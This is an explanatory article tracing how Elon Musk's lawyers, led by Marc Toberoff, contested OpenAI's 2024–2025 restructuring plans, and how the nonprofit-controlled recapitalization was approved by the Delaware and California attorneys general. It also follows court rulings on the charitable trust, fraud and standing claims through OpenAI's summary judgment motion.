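# How Musk's lawyers responded to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring under nonprofit control

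## The lawsuit and OpenAI's first restructuring plan, to early May 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. Elon Musk helped found it and gave it tens of millions of dollars, then left its board in February 2018 after a dispute over who should control it. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and two fellow founders, Greg Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman, in federal court in Oakland, California. He alleged that they had secured his money by promising to run a nonprofit, then used it to build a business for private gain. His lead lawyer was Marc Toberoff, who has his own firm in Malibu.

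Toberoff spent much of his early effort trying to block OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but Toberoff rejected the change and continued the lawsuit. His position is hard to understand without knowing how OpenAI worked before, what it first proposed, and what he had won and lost in court by then.

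### The capped-profit structure and the December 2024 plan

OpenAI ran on donations for its first few years. By 2019, according to OpenAI (2024), its leaders thought they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, their term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Donors would not give that much, so the board set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment.

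Unusually, the subsidiary put a fixed cap on the returns investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's answer to Musk's suit (OpenAI, 2025), the subsidiary also had to pursue the nonprofit's mission and answer to its board. Outside investors had no vote on how managers ran the company, according to *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025).

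Investors became uneasy about that power in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and then took him back within days. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders and others. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Ordinary shares carry no profit cap, so the nonprofit would have exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for a stake of fixed size.

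OpenAI said it was making the change because investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. A $40 billion funding round also depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). PBC status alone is a weak safeguard for the mission. The News International pointed out that the law only requires a PBC's board to "balance" mission and profit, not to put the mission first.

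Musk's lawyers called the plan a "conversion" to a for-profit. OpenAI called that description false, saying the nonprofit would continue to exist and be among the best-funded in history. Both sides were partly right, because the charity would have survived, and probably grown much richer, but would no longer have controlled the company that develops the technology.

### What Musk gave and what he claimed

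Accounts differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. The judge in the case treated "$44+ million" as undisputed, and press reports such as Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025) round it to about $45 million. OpenAI counts only cash donations and says it raised $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk, which puts his share below about $46 million. Some later accounts of the case give about $38 million.

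Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June without explanation. He filed the federal suit on 5 August. In November, the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) expanded it to 26 claims, including breach of contract, fraud, antitrust violations and racketeering. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has helped run several of Musk's businesses, joined as a plaintiff, as did xAI, the competing AI company that Musk founded in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, became a defendant.

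Breach of charitable trust was the claim that mattered most for the restructuring. A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property and makes clear that it is for a charitable purpose. The recipient then has a legal duty to use it for that purpose. If Musk's gifts created such a trust, OpenAI could not simply redirect what it had built with them. Musk also needed standing, the legal right to bring the claim. This is a hurdle for donors because state attorneys general are mainly responsible for policing charities.

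### The attempt to block the plan

On 29 November 2024, a month before OpenAI published its plan in detail, Toberoff asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things in place until trial. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk and Zilis (2024) asked the judge to bar any step toward turning the nonprofit into a for-profit and any transfer of its important assets. They also sought to stop OpenAI from discouraging investment in competitors, from sharing directors or sensitive information with Microsoft, and from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial stake.

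Musk's lawyers used his emails to support the trust argument. In September 2017, while Altman and Brockman were considering a for-profit structure, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. According to the motion, they gave that commitment and Musk then donated at least another $10.275 million in cash. His lawyers also relied on a 2005 California case about a donor who gave $1 million for a professorship at UCLA's medical school. The appeals court let the donor sue over the gift's terms, and added that it would have done so even if the gift had been a charitable trust.

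Musk and Zilis also argued that the court should block the conversion before it was completed, because undoing it later would be "grievously costly" for everyone. Their trust argument rested on the terms of Musk's gifts, not on whether the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved the restructuring, so the attorneys general's approval of a different deal in October 2025 did not by itself refute their argument.

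UCLA had accepted a gift with stated conditions, whereas Musk had only emails. Fortune (2025) reported that, at the hearing on 4 February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk's relationship with Altman was "built on trust". She replied that it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake". She also called it a "stretch" to claim irreparable harm to Musk.

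Six days later, Musk and a group of investors offered, through counsel, $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI rejected the offer. Meyer reported that Musk said he would withdraw it if OpenAI abandoned the conversion. Even if the offer failed, the attorneys general could use it as a benchmark for judging whatever the nonprofit received. OpenAI's lawyers quickly raised the bid with the judge, arguing that Musk had just tried to buy the charity's assets after saying that no one could lawfully transfer them. Musk's lawyers called the bid "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction.

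Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Most of the motion failed badly. As evidence of the alleged investor boycott, xAI relied mainly on news articles and could not produce a sworn statement from any investor. The two people accused of linking the OpenAI and Microsoft boards had both left OpenAI's board before Musk sued over the link. Neither Musk nor Zilis had standing to bring the self-dealing claim.

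The charitable trust claim did much better. The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" and noted that Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about their motives when he seemed upset. But there was no contract or gift document, and OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chances of proving the claim "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

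She said that if he did prove it, preventing a breach would serve the public interest and the balance of fairness would "certainly" favor the plaintiffs. She was more receptive on irreparable harm than she had been at the hearing, but the harm she accepted was to the public, since donors take tax deductions for gifts to a charity that then turns into a business. She noted in passing that the bid undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm.

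She also let Musk sue as a settlor, the person who sets up a trust. Older American trust doctrine did not give settlors that right, but she followed what she described as the modern trend. She offered a trial in the fall of 2025 on the trust claim, and possibly the related contract claims, if the parties put everything else on hold.

Lawyers disagreed about how much this helped Musk. Meyer reported that Michael Dorff of UCLA called it "a big win" because directors who went ahead with a conversion that a court later found illegal could face personal liability. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School doubted that a donor without a binding contract could control a nonprofit's choices at all. The early trial date was not kept, and by mid-April Reuters was reporting a jury trial in the spring of 2026, some months after OpenAI's deadline for finishing the restructuring.

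### California declines to lend its name

Musk and Zilis had another way to get standing. California's attorney general can grant a private person relator status, which lets that person sue over a charity in the state's name. With it, Musk and Zilis could have pursued the self-dealing claim despite having no current role at OpenAI.

The attorney general's office refused Musk's request on 14 April 2025, and his February bid again counted against him. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy, wrote that the request did not serve the public interest of Californians. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quoted her further reason: "It appears, however, that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use." She added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome.

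Toberoff replied the next day that the office had misunderstood the bid. According to Reuters, he wrote that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged. This was consistent with Musk's offer in February to withdraw the bid, but Toberoff did not say how much OpenAI would have to alter the structure for it to count as changed. On public benefit, he pointed to the labor groups, charities and former OpenAI employees who also opposed the plan.

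Musk's lawyers told the judge that the California attorney general's refusal to join the suit was not final and that they might challenge it in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). The attorney general's office declined in June to reconsider, MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported. The state was still reviewing the restructuring itself, though.

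OpenAI countersued on 9 April, calling the offer a "sham bid" and asking the court to stop what it described as a campaign of harassment.

### The order of 1 May 2025

By the spring the judge had split the case into phases, following OpenAI's proposal for which claims should go first and leaving most of the antitrust claims for later. On 1 May Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, decided which of the first-phase claims could continue. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Musk still had to prove the surviving claims in the table below.

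| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Survived | The judge had already refused to dismiss it in March |
| Breach of an express contract | Fell | Emails from 2015 to 2019 did not amount to one |
| Breach of an implied contract | Survived | Musk alleged conduct that could show an agreement |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | Survived | Musk alleged that the founders promised a nonprofit while planning a for-profit |
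| Unjust enrichment | Survived, including against Microsoft | It rested on other claims that survived |
| Interference with contract; aiding a breach of fiduciary duty | Survived against Microsoft only | OpenAI's subsidiaries acted as its agents and could not interfere with or abet their own parent |
| Aiding fraud | Fell | Microsoft's involvement came after the alleged promises |
| False advertising under California law | Fell | Musk had helped write the public statements at issue |
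| Racketeering | Fell, with permission to try again | Developing technology and forming subsidiaries are not racketeering acts |
| Claims on the nonprofit's behalf | Fell | Musk and Zilis lacked standing |

OpenAI had also argued that the fraud claim came too late. The statute of limitations for fraud gave a plaintiff three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the wrong. OpenAI said this period began in 2019, when Altman emailed Musk about the first for-profit entity. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the center of the alleged promises, and that she could not settle the question on the record she had. She did not reject the defense, and OpenAI could raise it again with more evidence.

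The claims on the nonprofit's behalf were derivative claims, in which a person sues for an organization that has not sued for itself and anything recovered goes to the organization. California law limits who may do this for a charity. Self-dealing claims may be brought by the attorney general, the charity itself, its directors, officers and members, and anyone with relator status. Musk had been a member of OpenAI until February 2018, and Zilis had been one until March 2023. Their lawyers argued that it was enough to have been a member when the disputed transactions took place, but the judge held in March that they had to be current members. On 1 May she applied the same reasoning to the claims that Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to the nonprofit. Musk could no longer sue on the charity's behalf, though he could still sue over his own gifts.

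## May 2025: OpenAI keeps nonprofit control and Toberoff rejects the change

On 5 May 2025, four days after that ruling, OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of its plan. Bret Taylor, the chair of the nonprofit's board, announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. He and Altman attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Neither mentioned Musk's lawsuit, though Altman cited Musk's xAI as an example of an AI developer that had chosen to be a PBC.

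### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

In December OpenAI had proposed that the PBC run and control the business. Under the May plan the nonprofit would control the PBC by choosing its directors. At first these would probably be the nonprofit's own board members, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Reverses Course, Says Its Nonprofit Will Continue to Control Business*. Taylor called the arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

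OpenAI kept the financial side of its December plan, under which the for-profit arm would become a PBC and the caps on investors' returns would be removed. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He argued that caps had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate the field, but not now that there were many developers. The nonprofit would receive shares "in an amount supported by independent financial advisors".

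Altman did not specify that amount. He and Taylor wrote only that the nonprofit would be a "big" or "large" shareholder. OpenAI was also still negotiating with Microsoft, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control".

### Toberoff's two statements

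Toberoff rejected the plan that evening, in two statements to the press that made different points.

Toberoff told Bloomberg that OpenAI's decision "changes nothing" and called it "a transparent dodge that fails to address the core issues" (*Musk's Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal 'Changes Nothing'*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). He objected that charitable assets had gone, and would still go, to "private persons, including Altman, his investors and Microsoft". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's lawyer says OpenAI restructuring is a "transparent dodge"* also quotes him as saying, "The founding mission remains betrayed."

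Toberoff told Reuters that OpenAI would go on building "closed-source AI", and that Altman, his backers and Microsoft would be the ones to gain, Hu and Tong reported in *Elon Musk to go ahead with lawsuit against OpenAI*. Closed-source here means that OpenAI does not publish the models or the details of how it built them. Toberoff also said the announcement obscured "critical details" of the "supposed 'non-profit control' arrangement", particularly the nonprofit's "sharply reduced ownership stake".

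An OpenAI spokesperson replied that by continuing a "baseless lawsuit" Musk had proved "it was always a bad-faith attempt to slow us down".

### Who gets the money

Toberoff had a point about money. Control of the PBC let the nonprofit choose its directors, but profits would be divided according to shareholdings, and the May plan left the December terms on shares unchanged. SoftBank, the Japanese company that had committed up to $30 billion, could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief told investors that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025) reported that Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment.

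Toberoff was less convincing when he described all this as a transfer of charitable assets to private persons. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered a similar accusation in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit had given assets to the for-profit arm in exchange for a capped stake, which an independent valuation had put at fair market value, and had kept the right to profits above the caps. It would now exchange those interests for shares in the PBC. If the price was fair at each step, the charity had lost nothing, so the accusation depended on the price, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

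Musk's lawyers also undercut their own complaint about the caps. In the *Second Amended Complaint*, which they filed later that month, Toberoff and his colleague Jaymie Parkkinen (2025) attacked OpenAI for agreeing to remove the caps "to amplify its investors' financial gains". But they also applied a reported cap of 100 times investors' money to the $21.9 billion they believed OpenAI had raised. On those figures, OpenAI would have to make about $2.2 trillion in profit before more than "a nominal 2%" reached the nonprofit. They called that implausible, and noted reports that the cap could rise by 20% a year from 2025. If they were right, the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps was worth little, and it might be better off with ordinary shares.

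Those positions are hard to reconcile, but a claim that pays out only after an enormous success may still be valuable if that success is possible. After the deal closed in October, Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* called the outcome "an enormous loss on the profit caps".

The public facts did not support Toberoff's phrase "sharply reduced", because nobody outside the negotiations knew the size of the stake. But his complaint about missing details was fair, and OpenAI's lawyers did not supply them in their letter to the attorney general. They promised a "substantial equity stake" and wrote that "details remain to be determined".

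OpenAI's lawyers also used the decision on control to resist a valuation of the nonprofit's assets. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned the state for one, and the lawyers responded that the request assumed "a change of control that will not occur". Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, so a nonprofit that keeps control has less to sell. OpenAI could therefore argue that its concession justified a smaller stake for the nonprofit than the December plan would have required.

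### Secrecy

The May plan did not address the complaint about secrecy either. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". According to Musk's lawyers, OpenAI had kept the workings of its main models secret since it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The nonprofit was already in control then, so leaving it in control gave no reason to expect more openness. Altman wrote on 5 May that "we want to open source very capable models", but he gave no date and made no commitment.

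This does not show that OpenAI had broken a promise, because the words "when applicable" leave it some choice, and Toberoff and Parkkinen accepted an exception for technology that would be dangerous to share. But they argued that if GPT-4 and its successors were too dangerous to publish, OpenAI had broken a different promise by rushing to release them. Musk could have made either argument even if OpenAI had never proposed a restructuring.

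### What "changes nothing" left out

Musk had sued partly to stop the nonprofit from losing control. In the complaint, his lawyers quoted a June 2024 news report that a change to for-profit status would end with the nonprofit's board "losing control of the company". They had also asked the court for an injunction against any step toward that change. On 1 May, the judge had declined to accept a brief supporting Musk's case from a group of former OpenAI employees. The employees had called the nonprofit's control of its subsidiaries a "fundamental safeguard", and OpenAI's lawyers quoted them in their letter as evidence for the structure OpenAI was now promising to keep.

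The reversal also gave OpenAI a better defense. The central email exchange in the case concerned a commitment to remain a nonprofit, and OpenAI could now say that it was a nonprofit and would remain one, with the nonprofit still in control. Toberoff said the reversal changed nothing, although it conceded something Musk had asked for. He would have been more accurate to say that it didn't affect his arguments about money and openness.

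Three weeks earlier, Toberoff had told California's attorney general that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged. The May plan came closer to meeting that condition than the December plan had, but did not clearly meet it. The nonprofit would keep control, as Taylor stressed, but its financial rights and the for-profit arm's legal form would change, and Toberoff had not said which of the three mattered. The condition applied to the takeover bid, so Musk broke no promise by continuing the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that without a change in control, the bid "would have no relevance" even if it had been genuine.

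OpenAI also overstated its case in accusing Musk of bad faith. Musk had a commercial reason to slow OpenAI down, and in its April countersuit OpenAI (2025) had accused him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI". But his complaints about private gain and closed models predated the May announcement, which did not resolve them. His decision to continue is consistent with both commercial rivalry and a sincere grievance.

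### How much control the nonprofit kept

Some observers accepted the concession as real. Fortune (2025) wrote that Altman and OpenAI had "backed down" and that calling the decision an about-face was an understatement. In *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control*, BusinessWorld expected the decision to limit Altman's power.

OpenAI's letter of 15 May supported this view more than the announcement had. Its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission, sell itself or come under anyone else's control. These are substantial legal powers, and Toberoff made his statements before OpenAI set them out.

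Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the December plan, was more cautious. In *An Open Letter*, published in April, it had asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and make sure the nonprofit kept control. In a follow-up the next month, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had to provide more detail. Because OpenAI had published so little, the group assessed what Delaware law would require of a PBC by default, without assuming any extra commitments.

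The default PBC rules would change what directors owe to the mission. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in their letter that, under the capped-profit structure, the company had told investors its duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Under the default PBC rules, they wrote, directors would only have to balance the mission with other interests, though the nonprofit could dismiss them if it disliked their decisions. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped organize Not For Private Gain, argued that OpenAI had to write its existing safeguards into the new company's certificate of incorporation, and that powerful investors had strong reasons to resist.

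Obsolete and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz were harsher. Obsolete argued that the plan seemed designed to calm both critics and investors by "maintaining the appearance of nonprofit control while changing its substance". Mowshowitz used the headline *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*. Such doubts had some basis because the two boards overlapped, and directors who sit on both would be supervising themselves.

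These critics supported Toberoff's suspicion of the word "control", but they wanted the attorneys general to secure binding terms that would make the nonprofit's control effective. Such terms would not have satisfied Toberoff, who mainly objected to where the profits would go and to the secrecy of the models.

### The amended complaint of 22 May

Musk's lawyers filed a new complaint on 22 May, the judge's deadline. *Musk Doubles Down After OpenAI Drops For-Profit Transition* (Koenig, 2025) presented it as Musk's response to OpenAI's reversal. The complaint confirmed that he was continuing the case, but it contained very little about the new plan. Toberoff and Parkkinen still described a "wholescale conversion" of the nonprofit that was "now in full swing". They also dated an OpenAI vice president's resignation to "just last week", a phrase left over from the November 2024 version.

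The lawyers had a procedural reason for this. On 1 May Gonzalez Rogers had allowed them to rewrite only the racketeering claims and a claim that OpenAI had breached the implied covenant of good faith, a duty not to deprive the other party of a contract's benefits. In a footnote they reserved the right to add later events before trial. The complaint is therefore poor evidence of how they would have argued against the May plan in court.

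Only two new passages, both in the claims Musk's lawyers could rewrite, come close to addressing OpenAI's 5 May announcement, and neither mentions it. In the good-faith claim, the lawyers accused OpenAI of "purporting to maintain the charity's control" of the business "when, in fact, the opposite is true". That accusation could equally describe the structure OpenAI had used since 2019. In the racketeering claim, they objected to the removal of the profit caps.

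Musk's lawyers cut the number of claims from 26 to 21, dropping five that the judge had dismissed, including those on the nonprofit's behalf. Zilis withdrew as a plaintiff, so only Musk and xAI remained. The lawyers said they were preserving the dismissed claims for a possible appeal. They kept the failed express-contract claim in the text because other claims referred to it.

To strengthen the racketeering claim, Musk's lawyers presented the founders' emails to him as wire fraud and listed his payments of $44,563,500 from May 2016 to September 2020. With Tesla cars worth $248,295, the total was about $44.8 million. In the good-faith claim, they added that OpenAI judged whether a director was "independent" too narrowly, considering little more than whether the person directly held equity in the for-profit companies.

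The claims for implied contract, fraud and breach of charitable trust had already survived, and all three relied on a list of promises that Musk's lawyers drew from emails and corporate filings. The May plan affected some of those promises more than others.

| Promise Musk alleged | Effect of the May plan |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would remain a nonprofit | The nonprofit would survive and control the PBC |
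| The nonprofit would own all the technology | It would have access to the PBC's technology |
| No private person would benefit from its assets | Unclear without a price for the nonprofit's interests |
| It would share its technology unless that was dangerous | No firm commitment |
| Any for-profit arm would have a fixed maximum return | The caps would go |

Besides a halt to the restructuring, the lawyers sought damages, including triple damages on some claims, and disgorgement, which would make the defendants hand over their gains. They also sought an injunction against unlawful conduct and an order compelling OpenAI to perform its alleged promises. For the charitable trust claim, they described the "primary remedy" as a constructive trust, under which a court treats someone who holds property as holding it for its rightful owner. They also asked the judge to void any contract between the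 defendants that conflicted with the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Such an order could have applied to OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft regardless of who appointed the PBC's directors.

Musk did not withdraw any claims because of the May announcement, and the March 2026 trial date stood. By late July his lawyers were calling the new plan a "cosmetic restructuring", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025). The judge wrote, in an order striking 16 of OpenAI's 55 defenses, that the parties "have repeatedly over-litigated this case".

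In August she dismissed both rewritten claims. MLex (2025) reported that she found the good-faith claim duplicated the contract claim, and that the racketeering claim still lacked detail about how the defendants had run OpenAI as a fraudulent enterprise. Those two claims contained the complaint's only new passages on nonprofit control and the removal of the caps.

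## October 2025 to January 2026: the approved deal and the fight over who may challenge it

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake in the new company would be worth more than $100 billion. It closed the deal, which it called a recapitalization, on 28 October, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California had agreed not to oppose it. Toberoff attacked their decision the next day. By then, OpenAI had asked the judge to end Musk's main claims without a trial.

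### The stakes at closing

The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Those figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. All the owners now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on returns.

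The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, such a rise would make the company worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI promised "significant additional equity" in that case but did not say how much.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

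### Whether the nonprofit's stake shrank

In May, Toberoff had warned of a "sharply reduced ownership stake" for the nonprofit. He was right that it would own only a minority of the company, and it ended up with 26%, slightly less than Microsoft. But that figure can't be compared with an earlier percentage, because the nonprofit previously had a capped stake and the right to profits above the caps.

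Evidence from the lawsuit shows that this right was remote. An OpenAI representative testified that the profit cap was "north of $250 billion", according to the judge's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Microsoft alone could collect up to $92 billion on the $13 billion it had agreed to invest by January 2023.

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that investors would have taken the first $250 billion of profit and the nonprofit the rest. It leaves out the nonprofit's own capped stake, the warrant, and any new shares that would dilute the 26%.

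| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit does better with shares unless total profits pass about $338 billion. A higher cap raises that threshold, which would be roughly $3 trillion with the cap of about $2.2 trillion that Musk's lawyers had calculated in May.

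The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became enormously successful, but gained in every lesser outcome. "Sharply reduced" is accurate only for enormous success, though OpenAI was founded to prepare for that case. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, because it was selling a claim on possible trillions. The warrant gives back some of what it sold, but nobody can say how much without knowing the number of shares.

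### What the attorneys general obtained

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the nonprofit holds those shares, it keeps the main powers that OpenAI's lawyers had listed in their May letter, such as appointing and removing the PBC's directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the shares.

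The new terms mainly concerned safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where Whitmer had wanted OpenAI to put its safeguards. On other matters, such as prices or how much research to publish, the directors can still balance the mission against profit.

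A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can order OpenAI to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be a PBC director.

At closing, though, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the PBC's board, and only one more had to leave the PBC's board within a year. California's remedy for the overlap was annual training for the shared directors on their duties to each board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, although the quick reversal of that decision tends to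 support Weissman's view.

California also obtained 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or any loss of the nonprofit's power to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not the power to veto these changes. None of the terms the two states announced requires OpenAI to publish its models, so Toberoff's complaint about secrecy remained unresolved, as it had been in May.

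### What approval does in law

Neither state ruled that the deal was lawful, and no judge reviewed it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Jennings's statement of no objection meant she would not oppose the deal on their behalf, given the commitments she had secured.

California's memorandum is a contract between the state and OpenAI, and the state can enforce it in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. He also relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, and he reserved all his rights. A clause headed "No impact on any other case" limits the terms to the state and OpenAI. Musk was not a party, so the memorandum did not take away any claim he had.

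The approvals still mattered in practice. The two attorneys general had negotiated and accepted the deal, and a judge would need a good reason to undo it at a private donor's request.

### Toberoff's answer to the approvals

Toberoff said on 29 October that "the AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

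"Hastily" was a poor description, because Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than a year earlier, and had hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. She called it "a long and intensive negotiation". Only the last stage was quick. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025, and the memorandum is dated two weeks later.

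Musk's lawyers had also given approval more weight when OpenAI lacked it. In their brief supporting the 2024 injunction motion, they argued that OpenAI had "not received, and may never obtain, proper approvals" from the two attorneys general, and that the judge should step in "[a]bsent such approval". OpenAI (2026) later quoted both passages against them. Their earlier and later positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a missing approval can be a reason to stop a deal even if having approval is not a complete defense. But once the deal was approved, Toberoff could no longer use his side's earlier argument that approval was missing.

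His argument that the attorneys general could not excuse earlier conduct was stronger. Musk's remaining claims concerned assurances from 2017, the transfer of the nonprofit's technology and staff to the for-profit arm in 2019, and the agreements with Microsoft that followed, whereas the states had reviewed an exchange of shares in 2025. If OpenAI had accepted Musk's money on binding terms and then broken them, a fair price six years later would not cure the breach, and neither attorney general had claimed to settle Musk's case.

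Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, similarly testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but "earlier" restructurings. His testimony helped Musk explain why approval did not end his case, but it also made it harder to justify unwinding the October deal, which Musk's lawyers first asked the court to do in April 2026.

### OpenAI's "usurp" argument

OpenAI responded in November court filings that Musk was trying to "usurp" the regulatory authority of the two states that had approved the deal (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*). California had already refused to let him sue in its name.

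The argument is much stronger against an attempt to overturn the recapitalization than against a claim that the founders deceived a donor in 2017, since no regulator had decided that claim.

In its April 2026 filing, OpenAI wrote that Musk knew of the planned terms in September 2025, made no effort to block the deal before it closed, and did not amend his complaint afterwards to have it reversed. If so, OpenAI's earlier argument that he was usurping the states' authority over the deal is hard to sustain. His May complaint still contained a general request to halt the restructuring, but his lawyers had not pressed it.

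Musk's lawyers did not try to stop the closing, perhaps because they had little hope of a second injunction after the judge called the trust claim "a toss-up" in March. That does not explain why they left the complaint unchanged, particularly after Toberoff had attacked the deal in the press.

### OpenAI asks for judgment without a trial

OpenAI moved for summary judgment on 17 October, eleven days before the deal closed. A judge grants such a motion when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Four claims against OpenAI remained in the first phase: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Musk had dropped his implied-contract claim on 9 October, after the judge made him choose between it and unjust enrichment.

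In its motion, OpenAI (2025) emphasized that Musk had not given it money directly. His early donations went to YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. Later donations went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to advise the fund on where to send it.

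OpenAI argued that Musk had no legal interest left in the money by the time it reached OpenAI. It said that if the gifts had created a trust, the funds and YC.org were its settlors. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2022 that a donor could not sue his fund for charging excessive fees.

It added that even a direct donor could sue only if he had kept a right to get his gift back, which Musk had disclaimed. It also argued that there was no trust to enforce, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts had reported no restricted gifts, and Musk, who had access to them, had not objected.

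OpenAI's last defense was that Musk had sued too late. His suit was timely only if he had no reason to discover the alleged fraud before August 2021. But he had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that his co-founders were swindling him. Altman sent him terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk responded to the press coverage by asking Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest" in the subsidiary.

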